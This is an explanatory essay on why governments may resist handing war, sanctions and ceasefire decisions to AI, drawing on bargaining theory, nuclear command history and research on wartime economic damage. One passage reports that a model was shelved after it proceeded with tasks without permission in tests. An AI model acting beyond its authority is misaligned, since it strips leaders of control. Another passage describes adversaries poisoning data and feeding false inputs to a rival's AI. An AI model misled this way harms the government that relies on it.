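# Why governments may be reluctant to hand strategic decisions to AI when they face rival powers and risk lasting economic damage

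## What it means to hand over a strategic decision

A government makes a strategic decision when it chooses whether to start, widen, limit or end a war, a confrontation or an economic rupture. Examples include going to war over a disputed island, imposing sanctions on a large trading partner, and accepting a ceasefire that leaves an enemy holding captured territory. A government delegates such a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) when it authorizes a system to act without a person approving the specific action. If the AI only informs or recommends, and a person formally decides, this is usually called decision support. Armed forces have adopted decision support quickly, while the major nuclear powers have pledged to keep the gravest decisions with people.

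### Strategic, operational and tactical decisions

Military doctrine sorts decisions by level. A US Army training course on the *Levels of War* puts national security and national objectives at the strategic level, the planning and conduct of campaigns at the operational level, and battles and engagements at the tactical level. In the case of the island, the strategic decision is whether to fight for it at all. An operational decision is whether to land on the north coast or cut the supply lines first. A tactical decision is which of two radar stations a pilot attacks on the first morning.

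Economic conflict has similar layers. Cutting a rival's banks off from one's own currency is a strategic choice. Somebody then decides which banks to cut off first and how long companies get to wind up their contracts, and someone at a lower level decides whether to stop a particular suspicious payment.

In *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, the Army's instructors say they cannot draw a precise line between the levels and present them as a spectrum. A small decision can also have very large effects. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that autonomous weapons working from AI-enabled target plans could hit sites linked to an opponent's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. A nuclear war could then start without anyone having decided to start one. A government that wants to keep machines out of strategic decisions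 therefore has to consider some tactical ones too.

### Four grades of machine involvement

AI can take a larger or smaller part in a decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, uses a scale that runs from systems that offer options for a person to accept or reject to systems that act without real-time authorization. Most of what governments argue about falls into four levels: analyzing, recommending, acting unless a person vetoes the action, and acting with no person involved.

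For example, a rival power might station warships off the main port of a government's ally and announce that they will turn back every merchant ship. The government would have to choose whether to wait, negotiate, impose sanctions, send a convoy under naval escort, or attack the blockading ships.

When software is used only for analysis, it sorts satellite images, ship-tracking signals and intercepted messages, then gives officials an estimate, such as eleven warships, supplies for about three weeks, and perhaps a 40% chance that the rival would fire on an escorted convoy. Officials draw up the options themselves, and the leader picks one.

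When the software makes recommendations, it also ranks the options. It might put the convoy first and sanctions second, with a projected cost beside each. The leader can accept the ranking, reject it, or ask for an option that isn't on the list, and no ship moves until the leader signs an order.

With a veto, the system does not wait for the leader's approval. It schedules the convoy to sail at six the next morning and sends the sailing orders unless the leader cancels them before then. The leader's control depends on how much time there is to object and whether the leader has any information about the blockade that did not come through the system.

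In action without a person, the government authorises the system beforehand, and the system then sends the convoy, freezes the rival's assets or opens fire without further approval. This grade covers two different arrangements. Leaders might write a fixed rule, for instance that the system freezes certain accounts once the rival's warships have stopped three merchant ships. People have then made the choice in advance, and the machine checks whether the condition holds. Leaders might instead leave the response to a system trained on data, whose output they cannot foresee. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. They think opaque machine-learning programs could be more dangerous than hard-coded ones, because people may not understand how the program reaches a decision.

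Officials more often talk about a "loop". The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) defines the terms. Under a US Defense Department definition from 2012, a person is in the loop of a weapon if it can engage a specific target only after an operator has selected and authorised that target. A person on the loop can stop an automated action, but the system can act without their input. In a fully automated system, the person is out of the loop. A leader who uses AI for analysis or recommendations is therefore still in the loop, while a leader who can only veto the AI's action is on it. Only the veto arrangement and action without a person amount to delegation.

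These terms come from weapons and targeting, where a human may have only seconds to veto an action, and they fit a cabinet facing a blockade only loosely. They also describe formal authority, but *Beyond Killer Robots* reports a concern that, in military settings generally, time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

### Terms from the study of conflict

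Resolve is how much loss a state will accept to get its way. Opponents cannot observe it directly, so it is a kind of private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength, goals or resolve that its opponent does not. The blockading power may know whether it would sink a ship to keep the port closed, but the opposing government has to guess, and the blockading power has a reason to look more determined than it is. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how a state could bluff about AI itself. It might claim to have an automated nuclear launch system, hoping to frighten its opponents without running the risks of a real one. The opponents would find the claim very hard to check, since no state is likely to share the source code.

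Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The intensity rises if the escorts and the blockading ships exchange fire. The scope can widen without any shooting, for example if the rival responds to the convoy by stopping exports of a metal that the other side's factories need.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missile launchers matter so much to nuclear powers because attackers have trouble finding them. Strategic stability depends heavily on second-strike capability. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes strategic stability as a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen under this condition, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

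Better surveillance could upset that condition. If AI-assisted sensors let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its means of retaliation and feel pressure to strike early. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers this scenario especially destabilizing. Horowitz is less sure it will happen, because tracking submarines across an ocean would require an enormous number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniaturized electronics that have little to do with AI.

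Submarine tracking also illustrates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A navy may want the sensors only to guard its own coast, but the state that owns the submarines cannot confirm this and has to plan for a worse motive. The same problem arises in the blockade, where a squadron coming to protect merchant vessels looks to the captain of a blockading ship much like one coming to attack.

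### Where armed forces use AI now

Most publicly known military AI works on tactical and operational problems. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017 to recognise and classify possible targets in surveillance data. During the liberation of Kherson, Ukraine aimed long-range strikes using software from the American company Palantir that combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems to find targets from satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have generated military simulations with a DeepSeek model. The US commander in the 2026 Iran war confirmed that his forces used AI tools to process data, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who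 is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (2026). In the nuclear field, the United States already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, as *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons.

That last statement covers only launch authority, and it relies on open sources about highly secret systems. In September 2025 Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into theirs to process more information faster. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since Shanahan also expected AI to spread through neighbouring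 systems. But Kimball is describing analysis and perhaps recommendation, and neither amounts to permission to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in August 2026, still treated automated launch as a future possibility and thought most leaders unlikely to adopt it.

Diplomacy has not settled the matter either. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, as the Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

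### Why nuclear launch dominates the literature

Researchers study nuclear decisions because the stakes are high and because the Cold War left real cases to examine. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more, and he refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. The alert was false, triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

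The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would automatically pass launch authority to lower-level commanders. Because a human officer would still receive that authority, Perimeter is a weaker precedent for automated launch than its reputation, though writers regularly cite it as the precedent. Horowitz also cautions that accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

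Nuclear launch is also a convenient subject because it is a distinct act. Shanahan thinks that states could ban automated launch fairly easily, and worries more about AI that shapes a leader's picture of events without anyone noticing. A treaty clause that forbids a machine to launch a missile is much easier to write than one that keeps software from playing too large a part in a decision about sanctions.

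This literature is large but has had little evidence to draw on. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that earlier writers had to theorise about how AI systems would reason in a crisis, without data on how they actually decide. Horowitz finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect strategic stability.

Some lessons from nuclear automation also apply to other strategic choices. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also occurs outside missile warning. Horowitz counts among its results the friendly-fire losses of 2003, which followed from false confidence in the Patriot air-defence system's identification of aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz expect leaders' dislike of giving up personal control to hold back nuclear automation, and the same dislike should apply equally to decisions about a ceasefire. Horowitz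 also notes that strategic stability, a concept developed for the nuclear balance, applies more widely in principle.

Nuclear decisions are a less useful guide to how quickly a government must act. A leader who must decide whether to retaliate before incoming missiles land may have minutes, although Shanahan adds that other nuclear decisions could allow days or weeks. A government weighing sanctions or a ceasefire will usually have at least days or weeks, so the case for letting a machine act first is weaker. The available training data also differ. Horowitz observes that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks because no large record of real ones exists. Sanctions and ceasefires have happened many times, so a system could learn from real cases, even if no two were much alike.

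Strategic decisions also differ in how easily a government can reverse a mistake. It can lift sanctions but cannot recall a missile that has landed, so a cabinet might let a machine impose sanctions even if it would never let one launch missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves warn against treating all military automation as equally dangerous, and see much smaller risks in automated drones with conventional weapons than in automated nuclear launch. The case against automated launch therefore does not rule out automated sanctions, which need to be judged on separate arguments.

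### The competing views

Opponents of handing strategic decisions to AI make two arguments. The first is that a rival's goals are uncertain, and a system that misjudges them could start a war neither side wanted or concede something the rival never expected to get. The second is that a mistaken strategic choice can damage an economy for years after the government reverses it.

Others think that rivalry will override this caution, because a government that waits for its leaders to decide may lose to one that does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that states losing ground might be the most tempted to delegate, and concedes that delegation could make decisions more rational. Some see an advantage in delegation because an opponent may believe a threat more readily if no leader can lose their nerve and call it off. Still others doubt that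 formally refusing to delegate matters much, since a leader who relies on a machine's analysis and its list of options may already have let it settle the outcome.

Much of this disagreement is over whether machines can infer an opponent's intentions better than leaders can, and whether a government can rely on its rivals' promises to keep people in control.

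## The case for keeping the decision with leaders, because an opponent's goals are uncertain

The first argument against delegation draws on a theory of why wars happen. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree to it without fighting, but they often fail to. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers an explanation for this failure that also shows why a government could collect far more data about a rival and still not know what the rival would fight for.

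### Why more data leaves the uncertainty in place

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can choose war instead, which costs each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

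Two governments might both expect to win a war because nationalism leads them to overrate their own soldiers. Their analysts might also draw different conclusions from the same facts about weapons and terrain, because war is complicated. Or each side may know something that the other does not. AI could plausibly help with bias and complexity. Private information, which Fearon points out would lead even perfectly rational governments to disagree about who would win, is harder for AI to address because the opponent holds the missing facts and has reasons to hide or distort them.

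Asking an opponent what it would fight for may not reveal the answer, as Fearon shows with a simple model. State A seizes part of whatever it and state B are disputing, and B either accepts the loss or fights. If A knows how damaging B would find a war, it takes exactly as much as B will tolerate, and nobody fights. Otherwise, under a wide range of conditions, A's best choice carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets B announce beforehand what it would fight for. A learns nothing from the announcement, because if A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined whatever its true resolve.

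In this model, State A rationally accepts some risk of war because it expects to gain more on average by doing so. A machine that calculated perfectly for A would accept the same risk.

Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders gave it little weight because they knew Russia had reason to say this even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, Germany's state secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Germany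 and Austria to back down. A language model given all of these cables would have had the same difficulty as the German foreign ministry, because a bluff can use the same words as an honest warning.

Governments can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, signing an alliance treaty, or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Such a step is informative only if a less determined state would hesitate to take it, and a less determined state would readily hesitate to create a real risk of war. A government may therefore get its best evidence about a rival's resolve from actions that also bring the two sides closer to fighting.

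Better intelligence can widen a disagreement. Before the war of 1904, Japan understood Russian forces in Northeast Asia much better than Russia understood Japanese ones. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had about a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked immediately, while Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. If AI gave one government a more accurate estimate of the military balance today, that estimate would be new private information, and the rival might keep bargaining from its old estimate.

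Fearon's argument has limits. Fearon also identifies a separate cause of war, the commitment problem, in which two states understand each other perfectly but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Spies and intercepted messages sometimes uncover what an opponent is hiding, and software that sorts intercepts quickly could find a revealing conversation that analysts would have missed. Still, an intercept shows only what someone said in private, perhaps before the leader had decided anything. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, goes further and treats the outbreak of war as partly random, which makes explaining an individual war much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

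### Prediction and judgment

Fearon's theory concerns what a government can know. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) examines how that knowledge must be used, and divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a rival starts moving troops towards a border. Satellite images of the troop trains are data. Prediction means using the data to fill in missing information, such as how many divisions are on the trains and how likely they are to cross the border. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be, including how much worse it would be to lose a province than to fight an unnecessary war. Action is the order to send reinforcements or hold them back.

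Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare the effect to a fall in the price of bread, which increases demand for butter. More prediction likewise increases the need for judgment, because somebody has to decide what the possible outcomes are worth. A foreign ministry that once received one estimate of a rival's intentions each week might now receive hundreds, covering every border post and shipping lane, and officials would have to decide which risks were worth acting on.

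The exception is when people can state precisely in advance what should happen in each situation. One act of judgment then covers many cases, and a machine can do the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Where goals are clear but data are poor, they consider automation risky because a system may efficiently attack the wrong target. For intelligence and planning, which have plentiful data but difficult judgments, they recommend that people and machines work together. They give people the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgments are hard. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) reaches the same overall conclusion, that greater reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important.

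The economic part of this argument is weaker than the bread and butter comparison suggests. Goldfarb himself, working with the economists Agrawal and Gans, finds that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also find that in complex environments, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Strategy involves about the hardest judgments a government makes, so better prediction may raise the value of judgment less there than in a company.

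The technology has also changed since 2020. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines had no understanding of why their predictions mattered. A current language model can rank losing a province against fighting an unnecessary war and defend the ranking fluently, so it is harder to claim that software cannot produce something like a judgment. A better argument is about authority, because the ranking commits a whole country and a government has to be able to say whose values it reflects. Denzel (2026) warns in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that AI tools can give military staffs plausible plans that obscure where somebody still has to exercise judgment.

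### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government faces a rival that is either expansionist, meaning it wants territory, or defensive, meaning it wants only to be safe. Before the crisis, the government puts the chance that the rival is expansionist at 0.1, an estimate called the prior. The rival then mobilises its army. In a crisis like this one, expansionist states mobilise with probability 0.8, and defensive states mobilise out of fear with probability 0.3.

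Bayes' rule gives the revised estimate. The chance that the rival is expansionist and mobilises is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the chance that it is defensive and mobilises is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The total probability of mobilisation is therefore 0.35, and the chance that a rival which has mobilised is expansionist is 0.08/0.35, or about 23%. This is more than double the original estimate of 10%, but the rival is still probably defensive.

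Now suppose the prior was 0.3 and everything else stays the same. The two products become 0.24 and 0.21, and the revised estimate is 0.24/0.45, or about 53%. The government would now judge the rival more likely than not to be expansionist, although it has seen the same troop movements.

The government still has to choose between confronting the rival and conciliating it. It may start a needless war if it confronts a defensive state, or lose territory and invite further demands if it conciliates an expansionist one. It minimises its expected loss by confronting the rival whenever the chance that the rival is expansionist is greater than U/(U + V), where U is the loss from a needless confrontation and V is the loss from giving way to an expansionist. This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 75% if a needless confrontation is three times as bad as giving way, and 20% if giving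 way is four times as bad as a needless confrontation.

| Prior | Estimate after mobilisation | Errors equally bad (threshold 50%) | Needless confrontation three times as bad (75%) | Giving way four times as bad (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | Conciliate | Conciliate | Confront |
| 25% | 47% | Conciliate | Conciliate | Confront |
| 30% | 53% | Confront | Conciliate | Confront |

When the two errors are equally bad, the recommended policy changes at a prior of about 27%. Two advisers who agree about everything the satellites showed and about how states behave in crises could therefore recommend opposite policies if one starts from a prior of 25% and the other from 30%.

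There is no established prior probability that a rival is expansionist. An analyst could count how many past rivals turned out to be expansionist, but the result depends on which rivals are included. The count might cover every state that mobilised in the last two centuries, only nuclear powers, or only this rival under its present leader, which leaves a sample of one. Many past cases also have no agreed classification. Fearon notes that historians still disagree over whether Germany wanted war in 1914, so even a very thoroughly documented crisis could be classified either way.

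A prior can be useful even without frequency data. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, rejects the common view that estimates of uncertainty in international politics are too subjective to help, and argues that officials make worse decisions when they avoid them. But one analyst could give serious reasons for a prior of 10%, and another for 30%. Better sensors would not settle their disagreement, because the calculation already treats the mobilisation as certain. A machine would also need a prior, which it would get from its designers or from patterns in its training data. A government that delegated the decision would be adopting that number, perhaps without anyone in the cabinet knowing what it was.

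The payoffs are also uncertain. They depend on how much a country values the province, its soldiers' lives and its reputation with its allies, and on how long any damage would last. Records of past crises do not show what these values would be for a particular country in a particular year.

### Few cases, false inputs and systems that exceed their authority

The shortage of cases would also affect the other two numbers in the example, the rates at which each type of state mobilises. Even where records exist, records of one war are a poor guide to the next, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out. The essay cites the American campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. A system trained on them would have learned a great deal about roadside bombs, but very little about how a great power behaves when it is losing a naval battle.

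Opponents can also corrupt the evidence. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them to poison the data that a system relies on, or to pursue aims and tactics that its training did not cover. In the invented example, an expansionist government that learned how the system worked could mobilise less often. If it cut its rate from 0.8 to 0.3, the same as a defensive state's, mobilisation would no longer help to distinguish the two, and the correct estimate would stay at the prior of 10%. The system would still produce an estimate of 23%, because it had not been updated to reflect the rival's new behaviour. Armed forces already work on this kind of deception. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes an accelerating competition to degrade and defeat adversaries' analytics, and the AI Frontiers essay mentions recent Chinese war games in which each side's AI tried to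 distort what the other perceived.

People fall for deception too, as Russian leaders did in 1904. But an opponent trying to mislead a cabinet has to guess how several people with different suspicions will react. If the opponent obtains a copy of the AI software, it can try thousands of false inputs in private and keep the one that works.

A government would also need to know that a system would stay within its authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This matters most in a crisis, when governments often plan to show restraint. A leader who orders a partial mobilisation as a limited warning does not want software to turn it into a full one, even if that would be more effective.

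### Why leaders would want to keep the power

All of these reasons concern the quality of the decision. The AI Frontiers essay makes a political argument that would hold even if AI made excellent decisions. The essay, which covers only nuclear weapons, predicts that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision to AI, now or in the future, because the people who would have to approve the change have strong reasons to refuse.

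According to the essay, leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives. They tend to be very confident in their own judgment and would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions because neither had ever considered the alternative.

In a democracy, voters would add to the pressure on leaders to keep the decision. The essay cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and predicts that a leader who proposed trusting it with nuclear war would soon lose office. The finding is about information in general, and people might answer differently about a specific military system with a good record. But a leader would have to propose the change before the system had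 one, and would gain few votes by doing so.

Autocrats have no such voters to fear, but the essay predicts that they will guard the decision even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorise the launch of nuclear weapons. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned AI for nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence about what China is building, since public requests may not reveal a secret programme, but it fits the essay's account of leaders who want machines to carry out orders from Beijing. Goldfarb and Lindsay's analysis suggests why leaders might want this. When they can specify their judgment in advance, automation lets them concentrate decisions at the top and rely less on subordinates. An autocrat might therefore be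 happy to let software replace his generals' discretion but not his own.

The argument is strongest for nuclear launch, where a single person often holds the authority and everyone understands what a launch means. It is weaker for other strategic decisions. For example, a leader might even welcome being able to blame a machine for an unpopular ceasefire. Voters may object to that, since they cannot vote software out of office. Goldfarb and Lindsay also worry that reliance on AI could spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable for what an armed force does.

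The political argument is much stronger evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do, because self-interest doesn't make a leader's decision any better. A president may keep control of a choice out of vanity and then choose badly.

### Leaders misjudge opponents too

The most serious objection to this case is that human leaders also lack frequency data for the prior and have no better access to an opponent's private thoughts than an AI does. Fearon lists cases in which, on the usual accounts, leaders misjudged who would fight: Germany about Russia or Britain in 1914, Hitler about Britain and France, Japan about the United States in 1941, North Korea about the United States, and then the United States about China in Korea. Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds formal models to forecast political events, describes expert political judgment as a poor source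 of reliable predictions.

A large survey suggests that officials judge uncertainty poorly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of the chance that various statements were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only about 57% of the time. When they gave one a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They were about as overconfident as members of the public recruited online for the same survey. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

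Errors of that size could easily reverse a decision in the invented example. If a needless confrontation is three times as bad as giving way, confrontation makes sense only if the rival is more than 75% likely to be expansionist. An official who was 90% sure would therefore confront it. But if such judgments were right only 57% of the time, conciliation would be the better choice.

The survey measured quick intuitions about questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials put more effort into real decisions, and careful procedures may reduce overconfidence. An earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were too cautious, if anything. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. But intuition shapes real decisions too. The survey's author cites the US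 decision to invade Iraq, which senior officials based on an intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

Leaders can also be deceived. The AI Frontiers essay reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and shared AI-generated images online. If a government refuses to delegate because opponents might feed its software false data, it has to explain why they could not also deceive its president with false images.

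Defenders of human control also cite past crises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports an argument that an AI programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. The AI Frontiers essay notes that many of the most dangerous American options in that crisis came up in the first frantic days and that officials later set them aside. Stanislav Petrov's caution in 1983 is another familiar example. These cases show that people can correct a bad first impression when they have time or a reason for doubt, but not how often they do so. Nor can anyone test what would have happened in the missile crisis with an AI in charge.

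A fair test would give leaders and machines the same evidence about many opponents and score both sets of estimates against what the opponents did. Such a test is possible at least for forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, propose "relative foresight" as an objective standard for evaluating foreign policy competence. Researchers have so far compared people and machines mostly in simulated crises, where the opponent's intentions come from a script or another model. Until better comparisons exist, the ways AI can misread a rival are a reason for caution about AI, but they don't show that leaders would read the rival more accurately.

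If a machine proved more accurate, a government would have good reason to use its estimate. Leaders would still have to decide whether a 23% chance of facing an expansionist was high enough to risk a war. They could in principle set that threshold in the software beforehand, but they would then have to state in numbers how much they were willing to lose over each possible dispute, and an opponent who stole the software would know their resolve.

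## The case for caution from long economic damage

In the invented example of the mobilising rival, the right policy depended partly on how much harm a needless confrontation would do. Much of that harm can come after the crisis has ended. A government can sign a ceasefire or lift an embargo in a day, but a country may need years to rebuild its factories and win back its customers. The second argument against delegation is that decisions with such long consequences justify a slower procedure in which a person answers for the result.

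Few writers have argued directly that lasting economic damage from war is a reason to keep strategic decisions in human hands. The claims about how long the damage lasts rest on published economic research, but the literature on military AI deals mainly with speed, error and escalation. The conclusion that humans should keep control because the damage lasts is therefore an inference, and someone could accept all of the economics and still reject it.

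A mistake that harms the economy for ten years costs several times as much as its first-year losses suggest, so a government should be willing to spend more to catch it beforehand. Lasting damage also delays learning. A retailer that lets software set prices finds out within days whether the software works, but a government would wait a decade to learn the full cost of a war, and by then the same system could have made many more decisions. Neither point strictly requires a person, since a second machine might do the checking. The reason to involve a person is political, because taxpayers who will bear the cost for years need somebody they can question and remove.

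### How long a war depresses an economy

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) study wars and economies between 1870 and 2023. They count 694 cases of a war starting on a country's territory, but the economic records they need exist for only 220. For each year after a war begins, they estimate how far output is from the level expected from the country's earlier growth. They let the effect grow with the number of casualties, and their main results describe a war whose casualties equal 2% of the population of the country where it is fought.

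In such a war, output in that country reaches its low point after about four years, nearly 10% below the pre-war trend. It is still about 5% below after eight years, and a full recovery takes about twelve. The wars last three years on average. If output moved in straight lines between those points, the losses would total about 60% of a year's output, though this is a rough calculation and not a figure from the article.

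Federle and colleagues found no systematic difference in economic paths between wars lasting up to three years and longer wars. A government that correctly predicts a short war may therefore still face a long recovery. Winning doesn't prevent the damage either, if the fighting is on the winner's own soil. Investors seem to underestimate the damage. Share prices in the country where the war takes place fall about 20% below trend over six years, but react only weakly at first.

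Economic trouble might cause wars, which would make these figures misleading. Federle and colleagues therefore read the historical record of each war between states and dropped six in which short-term economic motives mattered, but the results hardly changed. The researchers also warn that output is a poor measure of welfare in wartime, because it can rise while people work longer and live worse.

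The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty and publishes economic forecasts, reached a similar conclusion from studying conflicts since 1945. According to the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), these conflicts caused persistent losses, larger than those from financial crises or severe natural disasters. Even where peace held, recoveries were modest compared with the wartime losses. Workers returned to production, but capital and productivity stayed low.

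The averages also pose a problem for the argument. Output does not fall on average in countries that fight a war only abroad, and Federle and colleagues suggest that military spending makes up for their losses. Countries outside the war lose about 2% of output if their imports from the country at war were worth 3% of their GDP, while those with negligible trade and no shared border are largely unaffected. Estimates for countries outside the war have also changed with the method. The Kiel Institute's *Economic Fallout*, which describes a 2024 version of the research, put the average loss for neighbouring countries at 10% after five years.

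A great power attacking a distant, weaker state could therefore expect others to bear most of the economic cost, but it could not expect this in a war with a large trading partner. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output, and that a blockade of the island would cost about half as much. Those estimates cover only the first year, so they indicate the size of the shock but give little indication of how long it would last.

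### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard duration is to forecast, even after fighting starts. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade.

In April the IMF assumed in its main forecast that the disruption would fade by mid-2026, in line with oil futures prices on 10 March. It expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, rather than the 3.4% it would have expected without the war, and set out two worse scenarios with growth of 2.5% and about 2%. The National's *Global economy heading towards 'adverse scenario', IMF says* (2026) reported that by mid-May the IMF's spokeswoman said the world was moving towards the 2.5% scenario. Industrial Distribution's *IMF Expects World Economy to Grow a Sluggish 3% This Year* (2026) reported that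 in July the IMF assumed the strait would reopen within weeks and trade would be normal by March 2027. By then American strikes had already resumed and President Trump had declared the ceasefire over. In October the IMF pushed back its assumed dates to March 2027 for the reopening and October 2027 for the return to normal conditions.

World growth held up much better than the worse scenarios implied. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported that the October forecast for 2026 was again 3.1%. The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted, and that adaptation reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Investment in AI also supported growth. Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war* (2026) describes how the oil market adapted. About 20 million barrels a day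 had passed through the strait. Gulf producers sent some of this oil through other ports, producers elsewhere added 2 million barrels a day, and stocks supplied another 4 million. Demand still had to fall by about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter. Stocks eventually run out, so adapting gets harder the longer a closure lasts.

The damage was far worse near the fighting. In April the IMF expected Iraq's economy to shrink by 6.8% in 2026. By October it expected a fall of 16%, according to Khaama Press' *IMF Forecasts Economic Contraction in the Middle East Amid Regional Tensions* (2026). The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026) lists falls of 16.7% for Kuwait and 15.6% for Qatar. The forecast for the United Arab Emirates went from growth of about 3% to a contraction of 3.9%. The longer closure probably accounts for much of these revisions, since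 the April forecast already included a short one.

However, the IMF also expects a fast rebound, with growth of 7.7% for the Emirates in 2027, which would leave their economy about 3.5% larger than in 2025. This is much quicker than the twelve-year recovery in *The Price of War*, plausibly because a country that cannot ship its oil still has the oil, whereas it would have to replace refineries and power stations that burned down. The Gulf has suffered some physical damage as well as blocked exports. In April, *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (Gourinchas, 2026) already mentioned damage to critical oil and gas facilities. The rebound also depends on a reopening date that the IMF has had to move before, and in November Daily Sabah still described the war as unresolved.

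### The short war of 1914

Governments have misjudged duration on a much larger scale. Germany's war plan in 1914 called for defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. The Kaiser reportedly told departing soldiers that August that they would be home before the leaves fell, but the war lasted more than four years.

Some people had predicted a long war. Helmuth von Moltke, who had led Prussia's armies to victory over France in 1871, warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next European war might last seven years or even thirty. The banker Ivan Bloch argued in the 1890s that modern firepower would produce a long stalemate and exhaust the economies of the countries fighting. In August 1914 Lord Kitchener, the new British war secretary, told his colleagues to prepare for a war of at least three years. Some historians, including Holger Herwig, think that many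 German staff officers also privately doubted that the war would be short, but planned for a short war because they had no convincing plan for winning a long one.

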